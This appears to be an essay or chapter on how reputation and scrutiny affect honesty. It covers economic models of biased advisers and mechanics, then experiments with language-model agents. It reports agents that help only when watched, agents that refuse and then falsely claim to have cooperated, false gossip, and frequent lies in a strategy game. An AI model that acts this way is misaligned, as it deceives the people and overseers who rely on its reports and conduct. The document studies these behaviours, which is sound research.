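An agent that knows what it could gain by lying usually also knows that others are judging its motives, and it can choose its words accordingly. A seller with bad motives will choose words that hide them. Economists have shown that an agent with good motives may also adjust what it says, and may even lie, to avoid being mistaken for an agent with bad motives.

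### The adviser who fears looking biased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, a policy maker will think her more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. If those other subjects matter enough to her, she will recommend affirmative action against her own judgement. She cares only about good policy, but she has to be believed later to bring it about.

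Suppose a company is ordering 120 laptops and asks an adviser agent whether a premium or a basic model would suit it better. Each is equally likely to be the better choice. Half of all advisers are unbiased and want what is best for the company, and their evidence points to the better model 75% of the time. The other half earn a commission on the premium model and always recommend it. After ordering, the company finds out which model was better.

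In a group of 80 advisers, 40 of each type, all 40 biased advisers and 30 of the unbiased ones recommend the premium model when it is better. An adviser who correctly recommends it is unbiased with probability 30/70, or 43%, down from 50% before the recommendation. If the basic model is better, all 40 biased advisers and 10 unbiased ones recommend the premium model, and the probability falls to 10/50, or 20%. An adviser who recommends the basic model is certainly unbiased, whether or not the advice turns out to be right.

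Recommending the premium model thus damages an adviser's reputation even when the advice is correct. Morris proves that this happens in every equilibrium in which the advice conveys any information.

Whether an unbiased adviser lies depends on how much it cares about later decisions. In the model, the company's loss is the square of the gap between the share of premium laptops it orders and the ideal share, which is 1 if the premium model is better and 0 if the basic one is. The company therefore does best when the share it orders equals the probability that the premium model is better, so it should order 70 premium laptops out of the 120 after a premium recommendation and 30 after a basic one.

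An unbiased adviser whose evidence favours the premium model has an expected loss on this order of 0.215 if it says so and 0.438 if it lies, so lying adds about 0.222. But if it lies, the company will trust it completely next time. A fully trusted adviser can get the company to order 90 premium laptops out of 120, while one with a reputation of 43% can get it to order only 68. The better reputation reduces the expected loss on the second order by about 0.019. The unbiased adviser therefore lies if the second order matters more than about 12 times as much as the first.

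Beyond that point the advice gets steadily less useful. As unbiased advisers recommend the basic model more often regardless of their evidence, the company pays less attention to that recommendation, so a lie does less damage and becomes more tempting. Biased advisers also have less reason to push the premium model, since the company would hardly believe them. Morris shows that if the future matters enough, unbiased advisers' wish to distinguish themselves from biased ones stops the company from learning anything from the first round of advice, either about laptops or about the adviser.

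This collapse is certain only when the current decision is minor compared with later ones, so the lies occur where they do least harm. Scrutiny can also help by leading a biased adviser to give less biased advice for a while and by revealing who is biased. Morris finds that the overall effect on the company may be good or bad.

The result depends on everyone knowing which model a bad adviser would favor. If a bad adviser wanted the company to make the wrong choice, as Sobel's enemy does, no particular recommendation would look suspicious and an unbiased adviser could safely tell the truth. The same would be true if some advisers earned commissions on the premium model and an equal number earned them on the basic one. But if there were also several models in between, unbiased advisers would tend to recommend those, to avoid resembling either group.

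The unbiased adviser in this model tells the truth only to help the company choose well, so it isn't really honest in the sense used here. Morris notes that an adviser who also liked telling the truth for its own sake, even when nobody believed it, would be more likely to stand out from the biased ones. Such an adviser would still suffer for it, because among the 80 advisers, those who honestly recommended the premium model would lose influence to those who had told a convenient lie.

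### The expert who avoids the right answer

In Morris's model, the company always gets some advice, even if it is worthless. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) consider customers who can walk away, and find that an expert's desire to look good can then destroy all the value of the trade.

Their expert is a car mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −2. A good mechanic has the same interests as the customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made, but not which ones the cars needed.

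A customer who hires a bad mechanic is equally likely to get 1 or −2, an average of −0.5. If good mechanics always make the right repair, hiring is worthwhile as long as the mechanic has at least a one in three chance of being good. Suppose customers start 90% sure that the mechanic is good. A good mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After four replacements in a row, customers are 36% sure that the mechanic is good and still hire. After a fifth, they would be 22% sure and stop hiring.

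A good mechanic that has already replaced four engines gets a fifth car that needs a new one. The right repair earns it 1 today and nothing afterwards. An unnecessary tune-up loses it 2 today but proves that it isn't bad, and if customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, it then earns 1 in every later round. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, derives the discount factor above which the tune-up earns more than the right repair, which is 3/4 with these numbers. At a discount factor of 0.9, the tune-up is worth −2 + 9 = 7, compared with 1 for the right repair.

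Customers know that after four replacements even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That is worth −0.5 to them, so they don't hire the mechanic. But then the fourth replacement ends the business, so a good mechanic avoids making it, and customers leave after three. The argument repeats until no customer ever hires the mechanic. This result holds even if bad mechanics are very rare. Without the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, they may hire occasionally, but a good mechanic's average earnings still fall towards zero as it becomes more patient.

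Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, show that this can happen in many other markets where customers may stay away and any conduct that would attract them is sometimes mistaken for a sign of bad character. In one of their examples, bad stockbrokers always say that times are good, so an honest one may say that times are bad when they are good, to avoid looking like them. A selling agent could face the same problem with expensive laptops, because an unscrupulous seller would recommend them to everyone.

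Letting later customers see whether the repaired cars work doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. The collapse disappears if customers can observe the mechanic's whole policy, including what the mechanic would have done with a different car. It can also disappear if the mechanic can give customers a large enough gift, since the model's bad mechanic never gives one. This protection may not last, because a more sophisticated bad mechanic could copy the gift.

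The market would stay open if enough mechanics were honest, meaning that they always make the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation. With these payoffs, customers will hire if more than a third of mechanics are honest, even if all the others are bad. But if honest and bad mechanics are both rare, Ely and colleagues find that the honest ones must be far more common than the bad ones to prevent the collapse.

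Even in an open market, a mechanic can do better by protecting its reputation than by being honest. One honest mechanic in 32 will find that its first five cars all need new engines, and may lose business as a result. A mechanic that does one needless tune-up avoids this risk.

Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is also avoidable when every party, including the customers, has long-term objectives. A customer who expects to need the mechanic again may accept one doubtful repair to learn what kind of mechanic this is. The one-time customers in the basic model have no reason to do so, because the information would benefit somebody else.

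People in laboratory experiments seldom behave as badly as the mechanic. In *Is reputation good or bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) had a long-term player deal with a series of short-term players, and varied whether the short-term players could see the long-term player's past choices. Reputation was rarely harmful, but it helped less than theory predicts. When concern for reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, long-term players usually acted on their concern for the other player. This suggests that ordinary goodwill can protect people from the trap, but agents that lack goodwill don't have that protection.

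Outside the laboratory, customers pressure experts to give the answers they like. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms' overall failure rates also affected demand. An honest inspector therefore tends to lose business by failing cars. But the drivers may just have wanted to pass, so their choices don't show that they suspected the inspectors' motives.

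### When looking good is worth more

Praise for good conduct can make motives harder to judge. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who differ in both altruism and greed and who care how others see them. Rewarding a good deed, with money or a better image, creates doubt about why the person did it. The deed is then weaker evidence of altruism, and some people may stop doing it.

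For example, suppose that 40 of 100 sellers volunteer the faults in their laptops, 30 because they care about buyers and 10 because they want to look caring. A marketplace then starts paying a bonus for each fault disclosed, and 20 more sellers join in for the money. Only 30 of the 60 now care about buyers, so disclosure is weaker evidence of good character. If the 10 who wanted to look caring therefore stop, 50 sellers still disclose. But if the bonus had attracted only 5 sellers and put off the same 10, the number would have fallen from 40 to 35.

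In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) tested this by varying whether others could see a good deed, since only a visible deed can improve someone's image. Image was an important motive for doing good, and payment weakened that motive, which supports the model's account of how the two interact. The result also implies that some of the good conduct depended on an audience even without payment.

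*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents that differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action for show. As the stakes of being judged rise, observers learn more from an agent's conduct about its gaming ability and less about its natural action.

In a simplified version, each seller's candour score is its natural candour plus the product of its gaming ability and the stakes. The two traits are unrelated and vary equally among sellers. Natural candour then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores when the stakes are 0.5, half when they are 1, and only 10% when they are 3. At stakes of 3, a buyer who chose the most candid-looking seller would mostly be selecting for gaming ability.

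Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more observers see an agent's conduct can leave the existing ones with worse information, because a larger audience makes looking good more valuable. This complicates the case for public ratings. They keep observers from disagreeing, but if sellers can game a rating, making it public may also make it less informative.

The effect depends on some agents being better than others at gaming their scores. If every seller inflated its score by the same amount, buyers could subtract the inflation and lose no information. Copies of one language model with the same instructions might inflate their scores by nearly the same amount, but agents running on models of very different ability would not.

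### Believing one's own story

An agent can also escape scrutiny by being wrong about its own motives. Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that if animals evolve to spot deception, some will evolve to deceive themselves, because a deceiver that doesn't know it is deceiving shows fewer signs of it. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Trivers argue that people who believe their own story avoid the nervousness and mental effort of lying. They may also be punished less if others find out, because they didn't mean to deceive anyone.

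Let p be the chance that observers expose an agent that knows its real motive, and p′ the chance that they expose one that has hidden the motive from itself. If exposure loses the agent L, and acting on a false picture of itself loses it k, self-deception pays when

(p − p′)L > k.

Suppose L is 100, and observers expose 30% of knowing liars but only 10% of self-deceivers. Self-deception then saves 20 on average, so selection favours it if k is less than 20. If observers learn to expose 60% of knowing liars but still expose only 10% of self-deceivers, the saving rises to 50. Better lie detection therefore increases the advantage of self-deception unless it also exposes more self-deceivers.

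Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of the theory on 688 people in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). After a difficult test, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. In private, these participants then overrated their performance more than the rest did. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence by giving them imprecise feedback, and found that this made them more persuasive. However, these beliefs were about ability. People may find it harder to fool themselves about their motives, or they may find it easier because nobody can check a motive the way they can mark a test.

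Critics doubt that people detect lies well enough for self-deception to have been worth evolving. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If p is hardly above chance, self-deception can't reduce it much. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most such experiments involve trivial lies told to strangers who can't ask questions. The psychologist Robert Kurzban objects instead that there need not be a "self" that is deceived. On his view, the mind has many parts, and the part that explains a person to others can hold a flattering account while other parts guide behaviour.

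Kurzban's version creates the same difficulty for a buyer. Suppose a seller recommends older products because they earn it more money, but sincerely explains that it recommends them because they are more reliable. The explanation isn't a lie by the MASK benchmark's definition, because the seller believes it. The seller would pass a test of sincerity, and a language-model agent that misreported its own deception might pass too. Only the record of what the seller sold, and to whom, would count against its explanation.

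### When scrutiny does help

Later verification helps most when it covers what an adviser knew as well as how things turned out. The company in the laptop example always finds out which model was better, but honest advisers still lose reputation. Morris points out that truth-telling can survive if advisers can prove afterwards what evidence they saw. It can also survive if the evidence is never wrong and advisers care enough about the future, because any mismatch between advice and outcome then shows that the adviser lied. In both cases, biased advisers can't push the premium model without getting caught, so recommending it no longer looks suspicious.

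Better evidence alone does much less to keep an unbiased adviser honest. Suppose its evidence were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, but biased advisers still recommended the premium model every time. The unbiased adviser would then lie once the second order mattered about 15 times as much as the first, up from 12. If an agent saved its test results and price comparisons at the time, the company could check them directly.

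Assessors also need to know how common bad motives are. The table repeats the calculation for smaller shares of biased advisers, with evidence that is still right 75% of the time.

| Share of biased advisers | Chance of being unbiased after correctly recommending premium | Chance after wrongly recommending premium | Importance of second order at which lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 20% | 12 times the first |
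| 20% | 75% | 50% | 34 times the first |
| 5% | 93% | 83% | 240 times the first |

If only 5% of advisers are biased and the company knows it, an honest recommendation does little damage to an adviser's reputation. A company that wrongly believes half of them are biased gives unbiased advisers a much stronger reason to lie. But knowing the true share doesn't solve the mechanic's problem. Customers in that model leave even though they already know how common bad mechanics are and how many cars need engines.

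The stakes of any single judgement should also be low. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decision-makers whose data become less informative the more heavily decisions depend on the data. They show that these decision-makers do better if they commit in advance to using the data less than would seem best once the data are in.

The candour scores can illustrate this. Let buyers estimate a seller's natural candour by multiplying its score by a weight w, and let w also be the stakes, since sellers have more reason to game a score that buyers rely on. With both traits averaging zero and having a variance of 1, the average squared error of the estimate is

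(1 − w)² + w⁴.

If buyers make the best use of the scores they see, the weight w settles at about 0.68 and the error at 0.318. If they commit to a weight of 0.59, sellers game the scores less and the error falls to 0.289. The commitment has to be binding, because once sellers have responded to the lower weight, the scores are more trustworthy and a buyer free to change its mind would use a weight of 0.74. A marketplace could commit by publishing the formula that turns ratings into search rankings and keeping to it.

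Low stakes in this sense are compatible with Sobel's point that honest advice reveals more when much depends on it. In Morris's model, an adviser is also less likely to lie for the sake of its reputation when the decision is important. The risk of such a lie is greater when a minor question could decide whether anyone listens to the adviser again. A company could therefore give more weight to an adviser's statements about a large order than to its statements about a small one.

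Committing to use reputations less also gives agents that are honest only for show less reason to tell the truth. If buyers react half as strongly to what they learn, a seller that would have lost $250 in later business by lying loses only $125, so it will start telling lies that gain it $150.

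## Do language-model agents behave well because others are watching?

Researchers can test whether language-model agents are really honest by running the same game with and without an audience, or by varying how much the future matters. Most of these games measure helping rather than honesty, but one variant also counts lies.

### A donation game with public gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran the donation game with nine agents at a time, all using the same model. In each meeting, the donor can give up 1 to give the recipient 5. Each of the 36 possible pairs meets once, and every agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times.

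Only the two agents in a pair see what the donor does. In runs with gossip, the recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a public message about the donor. All agents can read earlier messages before they act. Zhu and colleagues call this system ALIGN.

Agents learn from their instructions whether they have an audience. With gossip, a donor learns that the recipient will publish a permanent message that may affect how others treat the donor. Without gossip, the donor learns that nobody else will observe its action. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents can work out for themselves that someone is watching. The instructions also describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and its only goal as maximising its own payoff.

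Zhu and colleagues first worked out when such an agent should help. Suppose that recipients report truthfully, and that donors help anyone who has no reported refusals. An agent that alternates between the two roles and always helps loses c now, gains b a round later, loses c the round after that, and so on. This is worth

(δb − c)/(1 − δ²),

where δ is the discount factor. An agent that refuses saves c but never receives help again, so it ends up with 0. Helping is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. Always helping is worth about −0.5 at a discount factor of 0.1, 2 at a discount factor of 0.5, and almost 200 at 0.99.

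Universal refusal is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if there is no gossip or if everyone knows which round is last. A donor in the last round has no future reputation to protect, so it refuses. A donor in the round before knows that the last donor will refuse no matter what, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

The proof relies on recipients gossiping truthfully, but they have no incentive to do so. A recipient will never meet the same donor again, so what it says about the donor doesn't affect its own payoff. It is therefore indifferent between telling the truth and lying, like the gossipers in Számadó and colleagues' simulation.

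### Removing the audience and the future

The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The discount factor was 0.99 except in the last two columns.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.5 | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
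| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 90% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 1% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 62% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, but all eight helped most of the time with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts for a selfish agent. It always helped when there was gossip and the discount factor was 0.99, which means that future rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones. It never helped when there was no gossip, when it knew which round was last, or when the discount factor was 0.1. Someone who saw only the runs with gossip at 0.99 would not have seen that its help depended on these conditions.

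Its explanations fit this behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.1, it wrote that the immediate gain of 1 outweighed any later damage to its reputation. At 0.5, it estimated that cooperating was worth about 2, which matches the formula.

GPT-4o Mini helped nearly every time there was gossip, even when helping was bound to lower its payoff. It helped much less without gossip, so it responded to having an audience, but not to whether the audience could reward it. Zhu and colleagues describe this as irrational over-cooperation. In the variant where donors also reported on themselves, GPT-4o Mini gave a selfish reason for helping, which is evidence against reading this as the real goodness that the test is meant to find. It wrote that helping might encourage a recipient called Kate to cooperate later and keep trusting it, although the two would never meet again.

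The results for some models varied widely between runs. The standard error is 24 percentage points for Qwen3-235B's 69% and 22 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 60%. This is not surprising, because universal helping and universal refusal are both equilibria of the game, and a few early refusals may decide which one a group reaches.

The models ranked differently in other games. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, sellers always earned 1 more per purchase by supplying low quality, but buyers could post public reviews. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again responded strongly to the audience, supplying high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. But o4-mini, which never helped unseen in the donation game, supplied high quality 82% of the time without reviews and 83% with them. GPT-4o Mini, the most generous donor, never supplied high quality without reviews and did so only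 13% of the time with them. So a model that behaves well unobserved in one setting may not in another.

### False gossip and persistent cheats

Some gossip was false. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, Qwen3-235B received help and then publicly condemned the donor for refusing, in a message that stressed the importance of reliable feedback. Recipients gained nothing by lying, so these may have been mistakes.

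Zhu and colleagues also introduced two liars, which always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the liars. The more capable agents compared public reports with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and helped the liars less often. In a separate test, one agent always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated.

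These results are more encouraging than those of Számadó and colleagues' simulation, where lying gossip nearly always destroyed cooperation. But liars in that simulation could become more common over thousands of generations, while the number of liars here was fixed at two. Both tests used agents that always refused to help, which are the easiest to identify. A mimic that helped whenever a report seemed likely to be believed would have been much harder to catch.

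The wording of gossip mattered as well as its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 and didn't tell agents what the numbers meant. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still helped 82% of the time, but o4-mini's rate fell from 98% to 20%. Its stated reason was that signals without an agreed meaning couldn't bring it any future benefit. When agents were told that 1 meant approval, o4-mini's rate rose to 99%, but Qwen3-235B helped only 36% of the time, compared with 69% under the original system.

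Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned from human writing what praise and criticism usually lead to. If so, some of the cooperation depends on what the models had already learned about reputation.

### Lies about one's own conduct

In another variant of the game, both the donor and the recipient could publish an account of what the donor had done. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped and the share in which they reported their action truthfully. The last column estimates how many refusals they admitted, assuming donors who helped always said so.

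| Model | Helped, recipients' gossip only | Helped, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports | Refusals admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | No refusals |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | About half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | Few or none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | About two-thirds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | Just over half |
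| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% | About a third |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% | About a third |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | Few or none |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's perfect honesty score is little evidence of honesty, because the model never refused to help and so had no refusals to lie about. GPT-4o Mini's 91% is also misleading, because the model helped so often that it would have scored about as well if it had lied about every refusal. The share of refusals that a model admitted is better evidence, but the estimates for o4-mini and GPT-4o Mini are rough because o4-mini refused only about 10 times in 180 decisions and GPT-4o Mini about 15 times.

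The chance to lie also seems to have made some agents less helpful. LLaMA 4 Maverick helped 94% of the time when only recipients could report, but 15% of the time when it could give its own account. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B also became much less helpful.

Qwen3-235B's reasoning in one first round shows how this can happen. The model recognised that reputation could make cooperation worthwhile, and it expected the recipient to report a refusal truthfully. But neither agent had a history yet, so it thought others might not know which account to believe. It refused and then claimed to have cooperated.

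This was probably a bad bet, because with these payoffs a faked donation is worthwhile only if it fools the others more than about 80% of the time.

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner weighed the same trade-off and reached the opposite conclusion. It wrote that refusing to donate would bring a small gain but lead future donors to refuse it, and that truthful reporting supported an equilibrium in which everyone did well. GPT-4o Mini told the truth because lying might damage its reputation. None of these three agents cited honesty itself as a reason to tell the truth. That isn't surprising, because their instructions were to choose whatever maximised their payoff and to justify the choice. Justifications written to fit those instructions may also not describe what produced the decisions.

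Zhu and colleagues conclude that refusing and lying was short-sighted, since the models that did it most earned the least. Qwen3-235B's agents ended with 0, compared with 15.44 for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's. But these figures compare whole groups, and Qwen3-235B's agents earned nothing because none of them helped each other. The figures don't show whether a single liar in a group of helpers would have earned more than its neighbours.

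### What the instruction to be selfish leaves open

The main limit on what we can learn about the models from these results is that the agents were told to maximise their own payoff. An agent that refuses to help when nobody is watching is following instructions. The same model might behave differently if its owner had asked it to sell laptops fairly, or just to sell laptops. The instructions for two of the other games also told agents that the welfare of others carried no intrinsic weight.

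The results therefore show how well the models respond to incentives, but give little evidence of their dispositions. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped 0% of the time without gossip, which shows that it understood the game and followed its instructions. GPT-4o Mini helped at a discount factor of 0.1, which may reflect kindness, poor arithmetic or a failure to follow instructions.

An admitted refusal is the closest evidence of real honesty, because the agent followed its selfish instructions and refused to help but still told the truth. But an agent may admit a refusal only because it expects the recipient to reveal the refusal anyway. A better test would let donors report on themselves when nobody could contradict them.

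The results matter to anyone who deploys agents with selfish instructions. For example, a company that tells its sales agent to maximise profit should expect a capable model to treat customers well when they can post reviews, and possibly much worse when they can't.

### Scores, gossip and cutting ties

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini start out as strangers. Some agents care about collective welfare and others about their own gain. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also assesses its own reputation and decides whether to gossip about its partner and whether to keep that partner. An agent that hears bad gossip about an existing partner can cut the tie.

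They tested it in three settings. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the group. In the third, one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. Its partner then put in money, which doubled, and the first agent could keep to the agreed division or break it. The third setting comes closest to testing honesty, because it measures whether agents keep their word.

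The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Without gossip or reputations, investment partnerships eventually ended as agents broke their agreements.

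In RepuNet, gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents had reputations, whereas in ALIGN gossip was the only way for an agent to learn about a stranger. RepuNet's agents could meet the same partner again and remember what it had done, so direct repayment may explain much of their cooperation. Their gossip also contained few warnings. In the energy-saving setting, about 90% of it was positive, and the agents they discussed most often tended to have good reputations.

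It is hard to tell from Ren and colleagues' comparison which part of the reputation system made the difference, because removing reputations removed both the agents' scores for one another and their assessments of themselves. When an agent writes about how others see it, that may remind it to behave well, even if nobody else acts on its score.

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on seeded altruists, which are agents instructed to care about others. Cooperation collapsed without the reputation system, so the altruists weren't enough on their own. But they may have provided the early cooperation needed for good reputations to form, so the results don't show that the system would work among purely selfish agents.

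### Reputation among different models

A real market is likely to contain agents running on many different models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had different models play one another: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Several of these are newer than the models in ALIGN. As in ALIGN, each agent's instructions were to maximise its own total points.

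The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game (in which everyone shares the benefit of each contribution) and the traveller's dilemma (in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other). Without any mechanism to support cooperation, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

Tewolde and colleagues then added several mechanisms. Repetition kept agents paired with the same partners. Reputation gave them a new partner every round, along with an accurate record of that partner's last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also covered the conduct of the partners met in those rounds. Mediation let agents delegate their moves to a third party with a published plan, and contracts let them agree to pay one another for particular actions. The agents themselves proposed the mediators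 and contracts and voted on them.

The table shows average payoffs under each mechanism, on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
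|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues report that selection raised cooperation to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. They left reputation out of this analysis because agents changed partners every round, so each pairing of models had no clear payoff they could use to calculate the next generation. Their results therefore don't show that selection would make reputation work better.

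Contracts work well because they change the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who cooperates will receive 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so a selfish agent cooperates whether or not anyone else hears about it. But somebody has to verify what each player did and enforce the payment, which would be difficult if the contract rewarded honesty and nobody could check the agents' claims.

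Reputation works only if agents reward a good record, and these agents often did not. They usually defected against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Concern about what other players might do appeared in 58% of their explanations under reputation, a higher share than under any other mechanism.

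Agents cooperated less in all four games when they had more information about the past, even though the fuller record contained what they needed to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

The agents also responded differently from those in ALIGN to the chance of future rounds. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record. A higher chance should make cooperation more attractive, but when it rose from 70% to 90%, average payoffs fell from 54% to 32% of the way to full cooperation. The researchers repeated each combination only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

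The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether newer models respond less to reputation than older ones. ALIGN's agents received messages that openly praised or condemned a donor, while CoopEval's agents had to interpret a list of past moves. Each ALIGN group consisted of copies of one model, which probably drew similar conclusions from the same gossip. In CoopEval's mixed groups, an agent with a good record could easily meet a partner that ignored that record, so even a capable selfish agent had less reason to build one.

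## Does a reputation at stake stop language-model agents from lying?

Some experiments count lies directly, by comparing what an agent says with what it does or knows. Of these, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to reputation, because it compares the same game with and without a record of who had told the truth.

In Bhandary and colleagues' game, 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini build up industry and military force, attack their neighbours to seize industry, and use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Each agent tells its neighbours whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did, and counted every mismatch as a lie. The declarations were false 44% of the time when the instructions didn't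 mention lying, and 65% of the time when the instructions permitted it.

| Type of lie | Declared | Did | Lying not mentioned | Lying permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Attack on A | No attack | About 26% | About 30% |
| Diversion | Attack on A | Attacked B | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked A | 2% or less | 2% or less |

The figures for bluffs are what remains of the total after subtracting the other two types.

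In some runs, agents also saw how often each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. The overall lie rate hardly changed, but backstabs became rarer.

A bluff counted against an agent's record just as a backstab did. In the condition for lying, g > δpL, the chance of exposure p was therefore close to 1 for every type of lie, but the loss that followed, L, probably differed. A bluff hurts nobody, and a diversion hurts someone who had received no promise. An agent that attacks after promising peace gives its victim a reason to retaliate and its other neighbours a reason to arm themselves. A record may therefore deter mainly the lies that others would punish.

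The evidence that a reputation at stake stops agents from lying is weak. Backstabs never exceeded about 2% of declarations, so the record can't have prevented many. Only an agent that has promised peace can backstab, so the figure would also fall if agents promised peace less often.

A group's success was also poor evidence of its honesty. Agents lied about as often with the record as without it, but 13% of runs without the record ended with the biosphere exhausted, compared with none of the runs with it. Agents also survived more often when the instructions permitted lying. In runs without the record, 40% survived with that permission, compared with 26% when lying wasn't permitted.

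### Ratings and deposits

Some of these mismatches may not have been lies. An agent could sincerely declare an attack, then change its mind after seeing that its target had since armed itself. But a seller that knowingly advertises poor goods as good is lying. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers running on GPT-4o traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller therefore earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good.

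In one version of the market, buyers' ratings were the only safeguard. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a claim of good quality. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who backs a lie with a deposit earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than an honest seller earns once p is above 1/4.

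| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Poor goods sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False claims fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. These are averages of only five runs, and the number of false claims varied widely between runs.

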